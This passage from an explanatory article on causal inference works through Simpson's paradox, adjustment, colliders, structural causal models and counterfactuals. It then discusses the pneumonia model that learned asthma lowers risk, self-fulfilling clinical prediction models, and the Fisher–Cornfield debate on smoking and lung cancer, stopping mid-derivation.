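# Causal inference and pattern recognition: how causal models and statistical learners handle interventions and confounding

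## Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, such as how many patients a drug cures or how a price rise changes sales. In pattern recognition, an older name for much of machine learning, a program finds regularities in many past cases and uses them to predict an unknown feature of a new case. The two tasks are easy to confuse because both use a table of data to produce a number, but the correct number can differ even when the table is the same.

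In a standard example, places in Europe with more storks also tend to have higher human birth rates. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) points out that a model fitted to those records will predict a region's birth rate from its number of storks fairly well. But the model will be useless for predicting what doubling the number of storks would do to births.

A statistical learner is a system fitted to predict accurately on data from the same source as its training data. Observational data are records of a system that nobody manipulated for the study. An intervention sets a variable to some value from outside, overriding whatever would normally determine it. A counterfactual is what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

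The formal tools are about a century old. The geneticist Sewall Wright paired equations with diagrams of cause and effect in the 1920s. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman (in 1923) and Donald Rubin (in 1974) built a separate notation around the controlled experiment. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl combined diagrams, equations and experiments in one theory. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) surveys that theory.

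### A treatment that looks harmful and helps

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients, half severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the mildly ill ones. Among the severely ill, 50% recover with treatment and 40% without. Among the mildly ill, 90% recover with treatment and 80% without.

| Group | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
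| Severe, treated | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| All treated | 500 | 290 | 58% |
| All untreated | 500 | 360 | 72% |

Treated patients recover less often than untreated ones, 58% against 72%, even though treatment adds ten percentage points in each severity group. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It occurs here because most of the treated patients were severe cases, who recover less often with or without the drug.

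If the hospital treated everyone, half the patients would have a 50% recovery rate and the other half a 90% rate, so 70% would recover overall. If it treated no one, the rates would be 40% and 80%, so 60% would recover overall. The difference of 10 percentage points is the average treatment effect, the mean difference in outcome between treating everyone and treating no one.

Here x is a value of the treatment, y is recovery and z is severity. P(y | x), read "the probability of y given x", is the probability of recovery among cases in which the treatment happened to be x. For treated patients it is 58%. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of recovery after someone has set the treatment to x for everyone in the population. When everyone is treated, it is 70%. Pearl introduced the do-operator because ordinary probability notation has no symbol for acting on a variable.

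Both numbers are correct. A manager estimating how many beds treated patients will free up next month should use 58%, as long as doctors keep prescribing as they do now. Someone deciding whether to treat everybody should use 70%.

P(y | x) can depend strongly on x even when P(y | do(x)) does not depend on x at all. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an espresso machine, where the gauge reading x is an excellent guide to the boiler pressure y. If someone breaks the gauge and fixes the needle at zero, the pressure does not change.

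### Graphs, adjustment and the coin toss

A causal graph is a diagram without cycles whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. The hospital's graph has arrows from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery, and from treatment to recovery. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. It makes them vary together even if neither affects the other.

Pearl stresses that the strong assumptions in such a graph are the missing arrows. An arrow that is present assumes little, since the effect it stands for may turn out to be tiny. The hospital's graph includes no further common cause of treatment and recovery, so anyone who uses it assumes that none exists.

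Given that graph, the ordinary records are enough to work out the effect. Adjustment means comparing treated and untreated cases within groups alike on the confounders, then averaging over the groups in their population shares:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The symbol Σ_z tells the reader to add up the terms for every value of z. For treatment in the hospital, the sum is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70. The raw recovery rate among the treated is also a weighted average of the same two rates, but with different weights:

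P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

Among the treated patients, 80% are severe cases, so this sum is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.58. The gap between 58% and 70% comes entirely from weighting by P(z | x), the mix of patients who got the drug, instead of P(z), the mix in the population, which is the correct weighting for the causal question.

An experimenter can get the same answer without measuring severity by tossing a coin to decide who gets the drug. About 250 severe and 250 mild patients then receive it, and 125 of the severe and 225 of the mild recover, a rate of 70%. In the untreated half, 100 severe and 200 mild patients recover, a rate of 60%. Because treatment no longer depends on severity, the difference of 10 percentage points is the drug's causal effect.

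On the graph, assigning treatment by coin flip removes the arrow from severity to treatment, because severity no longer affects who is treated. It also removes every other arrow into treatment, including those from causes nobody has thought of, but leaves the arrow from treatment to recovery. Removing the arrows from unknown causes gives randomisation a great advantage over adjustment, which deals only with the confounders that somebody listed and measured.

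Randomisation has limits. In a small trial, the two groups can differ by chance. The coin toss also determines only which treatment doctors assign. If patients stop taking the drug for reasons connected with their health, the causal diagram again has an arrow into the treatment they actually take.

### What to adjust for, and what to leave alone

Three small graphs show why an analyst should not adjust for every recorded variable. In each, X is the treatment, Y is the outcome and Z is a third variable associated with both.

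In X ← Z → Y, Z is a common cause of X and Y. Severity was a common cause in the hospital example, and adjusting for it changed the estimated effect from a misleading fourteen-point loss to the true ten-point gain.

Suppose the numbers in the hospital's table stay the same, but a coin flip decides who gets the drug, and "severe" and "mild" become "high" and "normal" blood pressure an hour after treatment. The drug raises blood pressure, so 80% of treated patients have high pressure, compared with 20% of untreated patients. The graph now contains X → Z → Y, where blood pressure is a mediator, a step between cause and effect. Here the raw comparison correctly shows that the drug lowers recovery from 72% to 58%. Adjusting for blood pressure would give a gain of ten points and lead doctors to recommend a drug that results in fourteen fewer recoveries per hundred patients. The ten-point gain measures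 the drug's effect apart from its effect on blood pressure, but a patient who takes the drug gets both effects.

If a treatment affects an outcome only through a mediator, adjusting for the mediator removes the effect from the estimate. *Applying causal inference to inform early-childhood policy from administrative data* (2023) gives the example of teacher training that helps pupils by changing how teachers and pupils interact. Among pupils with the same quality of interaction, the training would not be associated with their development.

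The third graph, X → Z ← Y, has a common effect, known as a collider because two arrows meet there. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins independently, so seeing one doesn't help predict the other. The common effect is whether at least one coin landed tails. Once we know that at least one did, the coins are no longer independent. If the first is heads, the second must be tails, but if the first is tails, the second is still equally likely to be either. Looking only at cases with a given value of the common effect has created an association between independent causes.

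The resulting error can be large. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023) gives an example of a regression (a fitted linear equation) in which one variable has a true effect of 0.20 on another. The regression estimates this effect correctly when it leaves out a variable that both of them affect, but the estimate changes to −0.19 when that variable is added as a control.

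This bias can arise even when an analyst chooses no controls. Suppose either of two unrelated diseases is enough to put a person in hospital. Among hospital patients, those without one disease are then more likely to have the other, so the two diseases look negatively related. This is Berkson's paradox, and it arises because the dataset contains only people who were admitted.

Controlling only for pre-treatment variables is sensible, but it does not always prevent bias. Suppose that distance from the hospital affects whether patients attended last year's check-up and whether they get the drug, while frailty affects both attendance and recovery. Attendance came before treatment and is associated with both treatment and recovery, but it causes neither. Because attendance is a common effect of distance and frailty, adjusting for it alone creates an association between them and biases a comparison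 that was sound without the adjustment.

Pearl gives a general test, the back-door criterion. A set of variables is safe to adjust for if it contains no direct or indirect effects of the treatment and blocks every back-door path. A back-door path is any route from the treatment to the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment and then follows arrows in either direction. The set blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on that path, or if the path runs through a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor any of its effects.

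The criterion takes the graph as given. The hospital's table is identical whether the third variable is severity or blood pressure, so no statistic computed from it can distinguish the two. That requires knowing what came first and what influences what. The data also can't contradict the hospital's graph, because an arrow joins every pair of its three variables. Graphs with missing arrows sometimes have testable consequences. If Z affects X, X affects Y, and nothing else links them, then Z and Y must be unrelated among cases with the same X, so finding a relationship there would count against the graph.

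### Structural causal models

A graph records which variables affect which, but not how. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything else that influences the variable, and in the basic version of the theory the noise terms are independent of one another. In their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht suggest thinking of such a model as a computer program that generates the data line by line from random numbers.

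For the hospital, let U1, U2 and U3 be independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and let ":=" mean "takes the value".

- Z := 1 (severe) if U1 < 0.5, otherwise 0
- X := 1 (treated) if U2 < 0.2 + 0.6Z, otherwise 0
- Y := 1 (recovers) if U3 < 0.8 − 0.4Z + 0.1X, otherwise 0

Running the program many times reproduces the table. An intervention replaces one line of the program. For do(X = 1), the second line becomes X := 1 and the other lines stay the same. When the modified program is run, 70% of the simulated patients recover. This procedure is the formal definition of P(y | do(x)). It assumes that, in the real world, changing how patients come to be treated does not also change how their bodies respond to treatment.

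The adjustment formula follows in two steps. The program draws severity first, then treatment given severity, then recovery given both, so

P(x, y, z) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z)

The intervention deletes the middle factor, which represents the doctors' prescribing habits, and leaves P(z) P(y | x, z). Summing this over the values of z gives the adjustment formula.

Hardt and Recht use a toy population to show why the direction of an arrow in a causal graph matters. Half the people exercise, and they never become overweight or get heart disease. Each person who doesn't exercise has a one-in-three chance of being overweight and, independently, a one-in-three chance of heart disease. Heart disease therefore affects 1/6 of the population and 1/3 of the overweight. But if we replace the equation for weight so that everyone is overweight, the rate of heart disease stays at 1/6, because weight does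 not appear in the equation for heart disease.

In the second version, the arrow between exercise and weight is reversed. One person in three is overweight, and only overweight people exercise, though just half of them do. Heart disease now affects 5/18 of the population, and making everyone overweight would lower the rate to 1/6 because more people would exercise. The rate among people who are already overweight is also 1/6, so observing and intervening give the same result in this unrealistic population.

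### What would have happened to this patient

Structural causal models can also answer questions about single cases. Suppose an outcome is given by Y = 2T + U, where T is 1 if a person takes a treatment and 0 if not, and U is everything else about that person. Someone who did not take the treatment had the outcome Y = 3, and we want to know what the outcome would have been with it. The calculation has three steps, which Kaddour and colleagues list under their usual names.

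1. Abduction: use what happened to work out the noise term. From 3 = 2 × 0 + U it follows that U = 3.
2. Action: replace the equation for the treatment with T = 1.
3. Prediction: compute the outcome in the altered model with the same noise term. Y = 2 × 1 + 3 = 5.

Predicting the effect of an intervention on the population uses only the action and prediction steps, and lets the noise term U vary from person to person as it normally does. If U averages zero, giving everyone the treatment produces a mean outcome of 2. The counterfactual outcome for this person is 5, because we can infer from the record that their U is unusually high.

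The calculation was easy because the equation was known exactly, which is not the case in the hospital example. Under the program above, a patient with a severe case who went untreated and did not recover must have had a U3 of at least 0.4, and treatment would have helped if U3 was below 0.5. One-sixth of the possible values from 0.4 to 1 are below 0.5, so the chance that treatment would have helped this patient is about 17%.

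But another program gives the same recovery rates as those in the table and the same result for every possible randomised trial of the drug. It assigns each patient two independent random numbers, one that decides recovery with treatment and another that decides recovery without it. Under this program, the answer for this patient is 50%. Other programs that match all the same rates give answers anywhere from 17% to 83%. A trial cannot narrow this range, because nobody can treat a patient and also leave the same patient untreated.

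### Three levels of question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts these questions into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). The invented hospital provides an example of each.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How often do the patients whom doctors treat recover? | 58% |
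| Intervention | How often would patients recover if doctors treated everyone? | 70% |
| Counterfactual | Would this untreated severe patient, who did not recover, have recovered with treatment? | 17% by the first program, 50% by the second |

With a complete structural causal model, an analyst can answer questions at all three levels. A theorem shows that for almost every such model, the facts at one level do not determine every answer at the next level up. To move up a level, an analyst adds something to the data. In the hospital example, the analyst used the graph to move from association to intervention, and the exact equations to move from intervention to the counterfactual.

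### The same ideas in potential outcomes

Many statisticians, economists and medical researchers use the notation of Neyman and Rubin instead of graphs or do-operators. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0). Researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes for each patient. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

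The two notations translate into each other. The distribution of Y(x) across the population is P(y | do(x)), and a structural causal model yields a given patient's Y(x) if one replaces the equation for treatment and keeps that patient's noise terms. What the potential-outcomes notation does especially well is to lay open the assumptions behind adjustment. The derivation starts by splitting the population by severity:

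P(Y(x) = y) = Σ_z P(Y(x) = y | z) P(z)

It then needs the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, also called ignorability: among cases alike on the measured variables, treatment is unrelated to how each case would respond. If that holds, the patients of a given severity who actually received x respond like all patients of that severity, so

P(Y(x) = y | z) = P(Y(x) = y | x, z)

Finally, the observed outcome Y of a patient who received x is Y(x) by definition. This rule is called consistency, and it means we can replace Y(x) with Y on the right-hand side. The result is the adjustment formula, and we can compute every term in it from the records.

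Writing Y(1) for one patient also assumes that the outcome does not depend on who else gets treated, which is false for a vaccine against a contagious disease. It further assumes that "treatment" does not cover several versions with different effects.

Pearl objects that hardly anyone can judge directly whether a hypothetical outcome is independent of treatment given some list of variables, and that people find it far easier to say what causes what. This objection is persuasive when the problem is choosing which variables to list. It is less of a reason to abandon the notation, since the two approaches give the same answer when their assumptions match, and recent work such as Stith and colleagues' uses both.

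### When data and assumptions fix the answer

A causal quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. Formally, any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same distribution of data must agree on the quantity. A small study of an identifiable effect gives a rough estimate that improves with more patients, but if the effect is not identifiable, adding patients will not determine its exact value.

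Suppose the hospital had never recorded severity. Its records would show that half the patients got the drug and that 58% of the treated and 72% of the untreated recovered. Those records fit the original story, in which the drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points. They also fit a story in which doctors prescribed at random and the drug lowers the rate by fourteen points, so the drug's effect is not identifiable from the records.

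The records still limit how large the drug's effect could be. If everyone got the drug, 58% of the half who actually took it would recover, and anywhere from none to all of the other half might, so the overall recovery rate must lie between 29% and 79%. The same reasoning puts the rate with no treatment between 36% and 86%. The average treatment effect is therefore between a loss of 57 percentage points and a gain of 43, so the records alone don't show whether the drug helps.

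Recording severity makes the effect identifiable if there is no unmeasured confounding and if overlap holds, the assumption that every kind of case has some chance of receiving each treatment. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, the records would contain no untreated severe patients, and the 40% in the calculation would have to come from another source.

Analysts can check the data for failures of overlap by looking for groups in which nearly everyone or nearly no one gets the treatment. They have no such check for unmeasured confounding. If the doctors also based their decisions on something they never wrote down, such as how a patient looked when walking in, analysts could not tell from the records.

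### What a statistical learner aims at

A supervised learner, the most common kind of statistical learner, trains on cases labeled with the right answer. A formula called the loss measures the error in each prediction, and training adjusts the learner's internal numbers to make the average loss small.

The best possible prediction depends on the choice of loss. Squared loss is the square of the difference between the prediction and the outcome. For a group whose outcomes have mean m, predicting the number c gives an average loss of the variance of the outcomes plus (m − c)². The variance does not depend on c, so the best prediction is m. If recovery is coded as 1 and failure as 0, m is the recovery rate.

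Log loss, the usual choice for predicting categories, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to what happened. If the learner predicts a recovery probability of q for treated patients, its average loss is −0.58 log q − 0.42 log(1 − q). Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.58/q = 0.42/(1 − q), so q = 0.58.

Some losses don't require a learner to estimate a probability. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) tabulates the targets of the standard losses. If the loss counts wrong classifications, the learner only needs to identify the more likely class, so the best output is the same whether that class has a 55% or a 95% chance. All the targets in the table are features of the distribution of y given x in the population that supplied the data.

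A learner given only whether the hospital's patients got the drug will therefore converge on 58% and 72% as it gets more data. If it is also given severity, it will converge on the four rates in the table, which the adjustment formula needs. Learners estimate such rates very well, even with hundreds of variables instead of one. Someone still has to average the rates with the right weights, and to know to include severity but not a later blood-pressure reading.

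Predictive accuracy is a poor guide to that choice. *Paradoxical Collider Effect in the Analysis of Non-Communicable Disease Epidemiological Data* (2018) notes that adding a common effect can make predictions more accurate while biasing the estimate of a causal effect. The reading helps a learner predict, and Kaddour and colleagues remark that it would be wasteful for a learner to ignore such information unless instructed to.

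Pearl concludes that changing the loss does not help, because a system that optimises some property of the observed data, without reference to anything outside them, remains at the level of association. This is true of passively collected records, as the two stories behind the hospital's table prove in a small case. Pearl's argument does not show that learners cannot produce causal answers, because the obstacle is how the data came about and what the analyst is willing to assume. The same learner, trained with the same loss on the records of the coin-toss trial, would arrive at 70% and 60%.

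## A pneumonia model that learned asthma lowers the risk of death

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained several kinds of program to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and is more comfortable. One program learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. The records did contain this pattern, but doctors who relied on it would have sent home asthma patients who needed urgent care.

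### Eight models and 14,199 patients

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight prediction methods using records from 78 American hospitals. The records covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died. The researchers used 46 variables from each patient's admission review, such as age, asthma, blood pressure and chest X-ray findings. All the patients were inpatients, and none of the variables described their later treatment.

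The models included logistic regression (a weighted sum of the variables, converted into a probability), a neural network, and a program that learned if-then rules. Two others used algorithms for discovering causal graphs, but only to choose predictors. The researchers trained each model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

For each model, the researchers counted the deaths among the test patients with the lowest predicted risk. Fewer than 1.5% of patients in the lowest-risk 30% had died, whichever model made the predictions. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of one another at every cutoff from the lowest-risk 10% to the lowest-risk 60%.

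*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports a clearer lead for the neural network on a different measure, the AUC. This is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on these records, and it was 0.86 against 0.77 on another pneumonia dataset.

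### How the rule came to light

Rich Caruana worked on the original study and later described the asthma rule with colleagues in the 2015 paper. The 1997 paper does not mention it. The rule learner was less accurate than the neural network, but people could read its rules, and one of them was that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of death. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

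The pattern is well supported, since Caruana and colleagues found it again when they trained a new model on the same 14,199 patients. The explanation is plausible, but it cannot be tested with these records because they don't show who received intensive care. People with asthma may also seek help sooner, or doctors may admit them with milder pneumonia. Either would make asthma look protective among inpatients even if everyone got the same care.

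The team reasoned that if the rule learner had learned the asthma pattern, the neural network had too. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining without the asthma patients or deleting the asthma variable, but they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might recommend sending them home.

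So the team used logistic regression, even though it was less accurate. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct this by changing one weight from negative to zero or positive.

### Why a correct pattern gave bad advice

Suppose a group of hospitals has 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 of them with asthma. Doctors send everyone with asthma to intensive care, where 5% of them die. They send everyone else to an ordinary ward, where 11% die. If the asthma patients were treated on the ward instead, 15% of them would die, and if they were sent home, 25% would.

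A learner trained on these records will correctly predict a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 11% for the rest. The hospitals then decide to treat at home anyone with a predicted risk below 8%.

| Group | Care before | Deaths before | Care with the model | Deaths with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma (1,000) | Intensive care | 50 (5%) | Home | 250 (25%) |
| No asthma (9,000) | Ward | 990 (11%) | Ward | 990 (11%) |
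| All (10,000) | | 1,040 (10.4%) | | 1,240 (12.4%) |

The new policy kills 200 more people. If c stands for the kind of care, the risk that the learner estimated is

P(death | asthma) = Σ_c P(death | asthma, c) P(c | asthma)

The first factor describes how patients respond to each kind of care, and the second describes what doctors do. The old policy puts all the weight on intensive care, which makes the sum 5%, while the new policy puts it all on home treatment, which makes the sum 25%. The mistake was to use a prediction made under one treatment policy to choose a different one.

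The causal graph has arrows from asthma to care, from care to death, and from asthma directly to death. Care is therefore a mediator between asthma and death, not a confounder. If nothing else links asthma and death, asthma does lower the death rate by six percentage points under the old policy, because it gets patients into intensive care.

The hospitals, however, are choosing the care, so for their decision care is the treatment and asthma is a confounder. Adjusting for asthma would be the right approach if the records included asthma patients treated at home. They include none, so overlap fails and no method could estimate the 25% from the records.

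Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that their approach assumes that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) state the same limitation for the rule learner in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. The assumption is likely to fail for patients like those with asthma.

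Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would show how the choice affects their risk of death, but Cooper and colleagues considered this unethical because some severely ill patients would be denied hospital care. They planned instead to use records of both inpatients and outpatients. They also suggested a trial that would randomly give some doctors access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

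### Why testing did not reveal the problem

Held-out data are cases that researchers set aside during training and use to check a model's accuracy. In the invented hospitals, the held-out asthma patients also went to intensive care, and 5% of them died. Predicting 5% for them gives an average squared loss of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Predicting 25%, the risk that matters for the decision, gives 0.0475 + (0.05 − 0.25)² = 0.0875. Choosing the model with the lower loss would therefore mean choosing the one that predicts 5%, which is the dangerous one to use.

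More records of the same kind would not have helped. Cooper and colleagues found that the neural network's error barely fell beyond about 3,000 training cases, and they had more than three times that many. Classifiers that fail in a new environment have a related weakness, but here using the model changes the environment.

Caruana and colleagues' answer was to build an accurate model that people can read and edit. If p is the probability of death, their model has the form

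log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Each f_j is a curve showing how much one variable adds to or subtracts from the risk score, and each f_ij does the same for a pair of variables. The pneumonia model has 46 curves and 10 pairs. It reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so in this case making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy.

A doctor can find the asthma curve and flatten or invert it. The researchers also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. They suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier and more aggressive care.

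But a readable model shows only what its predictions depend on. For example, it predicts lower risk for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney-related blood test. This is probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well, and skipping it would not make a patient safer. Caruana and colleagues warn that the model's curves would change if someone added or removed a correlated variable and retrained it.

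Doctors noticed the asthma error because they knew that the direction was wrong. The cancer curve also reflects how hospitals treat patients, and the risk increase it shows could be badly wrong in size for someone at home. It raises no suspicion because doctors expect cancer to increase the risk. Correcting the asthma weight also requires knowledge from outside the data. A doctor knows that the weight should be positive, but how large it should be can't be determined from the inpatient records.

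### Predictions that come true because people act on them

With the numbers above, the asthma model's AUC would fall from 0.53 to 0.44 once the hospitals acted on its predictions, so the damage would eventually show up in its accuracy. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that other models can harm patients while the models' AUC rises.

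One example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A medical centre that has treated everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it decides to treat only those with the longest expected survival. A model trained on past records correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients it helps most.

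Suppose the two groups are equally large. After six months, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours are alive, with or without radiotherapy. Among patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% are alive with treatment and 20% without. The model's AUC is 0.60 before the change and rises to 0.71 afterwards, because the groups' survival rates are further apart. Anyone monitoring only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

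Whether a rising AUC is good or bad news depends on the old policy and on who gets treated under the new one:

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
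| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row, and the asthma model belongs in the third if the treatment is hospital care. The proof covers a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature, a stable mix of patients, and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects. They used no patient data, so the work shows that such harm can happen but not how often.

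They also looked at calibration. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, 20% have the outcome. For a group of patients with feature x,

new outcome rate − old outcome rate = (new treatment − old treatment) × effect of treatment

where treatment is 1 if the group gets it and 0 if not. If the same predictions are calibrated both before and after doctors start using the model, the left side must be zero. Then either the group's treatment did not change, or the treatment does nothing for that group. So in this setting, a model that stays perfectly calibrated has made no difference to anyone's outcome.

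When a model has drifted, retraining it on recent data can make the problem worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with lung failure. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients therefore don't get ECMO and die, and after being retrained on data that includes their deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients.

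In their second example, by contrast, a model warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse, and doctors prevent it by giving fluids. The prediction then counts as an error, so the model appears less accurate as its warnings save more lives.

As partial fixes, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. Hospitals could also care for some patients without using the model, to get data that its predictions haven't influenced, but *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes the ethical problem of choosing patients who will not receive the recommended treatment.

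*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) considers a learner that accounts for its own influence by estimating what outcome would follow each prediction it might issue. This makes its predictions more accurate, but a palliative care patient needs a good outcome, and the same learner can lead to better or worse outcomes depending on the rule for choosing which prediction to issue.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend two larger changes. One is to build models that predict outcomes under each possible treatment, which requires either good trial data or no unmeasured confounding. The other is to test models the way drugs are tested, by randomly giving some care teams access to a model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other teams' patients. Cooper and colleagues proposed a similar trial in 1997.

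### When a pure predictor is enough

Many decisions can be made without a causal model. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) gives the example that someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only the chance of rain.

Let a be the action, Y the outcome and π(a, Y) the payoff. The effect on the payoff of doing slightly more of a is

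dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂a)

The term ∂π/∂a is the direct value of the action. This value can depend on Y, since an umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains, so calculating it requires a prediction of Y. The other term is the value that comes from changing Y, and calculating it requires causal knowledge. Umbrellas don't affect the weather, so ∂Y/∂a is zero and only the prediction matters. A rain dance has no direct value in this example, so its value depends entirely on whether ∂Y/∂a is zero.

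Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it does little for someone who will die within the year. They trained a model on 65,395 older Americans who had the surgery, using 3,305 variables from insurance claims, and tested it on another 32,695. Between one and twelve months after surgery, 4.2% of patients died, but among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, 24% did. The researchers estimate that giving this group's operations to eligible patients at middling risk would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year, but would delay surgery for some 38,500 people who would have survived.

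A pure predictor is enough here if the operation does not change who dies in that period and the benefit of surgery for those who live is already known. The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the surgery could have caused some of them. They also checked whether the riskiest patients might benefit most, and found that signs of need, such as doctor visits for joint pain, varied little with predicted risk. Both steps rest on causal assumptions, but these are much easier to defend than the assumption that pneumonia patients would do as well at home.

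The records must also contain outcomes for the kind of case the decision concerns. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied judges who decide whether defendants should wait for trial in jail. The decision depends on predicting what a defendant would do if released, but the records don't show this for anyone the judge jailed. The researchers therefore had to estimate what would have happened under different decisions before they could say that an algorithm would do better than the judges.

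A risk score can also be a useful guide when the action changes the outcome, if the people at highest risk without treatment gain the most from it. Doctors expect this of cholesterol-lowering drugs, which they give to patients with a high risk of a heart attack. It is not true of ECMO. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that ECMO can be futile for some patients at high risk of death, such as those with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, but could still help others at high risk.

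## Smoking and lung cancer: what a causal graph adds to the data

Around 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill interviewed roughly 1,500 hospital patients with lung cancer, and a similar number with other illnesses, about how much they smoked. Cigarette smokers, and heavy smokers in particular, were more common among the cancer patients. By 1958 about nineteen studies in different countries had found the same association. The statistician R. A. Fisher, who had made randomisation a standard part of agricultural experiments, thought these studies merely repeated the same kind of inconclusive evidence.

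In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, Fisher (1958) considered three explanations for the link between smoking and lung cancer. Smoking might cause lung cancer. The early stages of lung cancer might cause smoking, since a slight inflammation of the lungs could lead people to smoke for comfort years before a diagnosis. Or something else might cause both. Fisher thought a common cause was the most likely explanation and genes were the obvious candidate.

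A randomized trial would have excluded the last two explanations, but nobody could have run one. Researchers would have had to forbid a thousand randomly chosen teenagers from smoking and make another thousand smoke thirty cigarettes a day.

Fisher also had some evidence. In Doll and Hill's first survey, fewer of the cancer patients than of the other patients said they inhaled, which is odd if smoke in the lungs causes the disease. Doll and Hill suspected that patients had misunderstood the question. *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions* (Schield, 1999) recounts that Fisher also had figures on twins. Smoking habits were distinctly different in 51% of fraternal pairs but only 24% of identical pairs, so genes probably influence smoking.

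### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues published a review that took up the objections. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) describes the hidden common cause as the hardest objection to answer. Cornfield's group calculated how strong such a cause would have to be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) calls this the first empirical use of sensitivity analysis, the study of how far a conclusion depends on its assumptions.

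Suppose that smoking has no effect and a gene is responsible for the whole association. Carriers of the gene have a cancer risk of a, and everyone else has a lower risk, b. The gene is present in a fraction p₁ of smokers and a smaller fraction p₀ of non-smokers. The risks among smokers and non-smokers are then

R₁ = p₁a + (1 − p₁)b

R₀ = p₀a + (1 − p₀)b

Dividing the first equation by p₁ and the second by p₀ gives

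R₁/p₁ = a + b(1 − p₁)/p₁

R₀/p₀ = a + b(1 − p₀)/p₀

Because p₁ is larger than p₀, the fraction (1 − p₁)/p₁ is smaller than (1 − p₀)/p₀. So R₁/p₁ is at most R₀/p₀, and rearranging gives Cornfield's bound:

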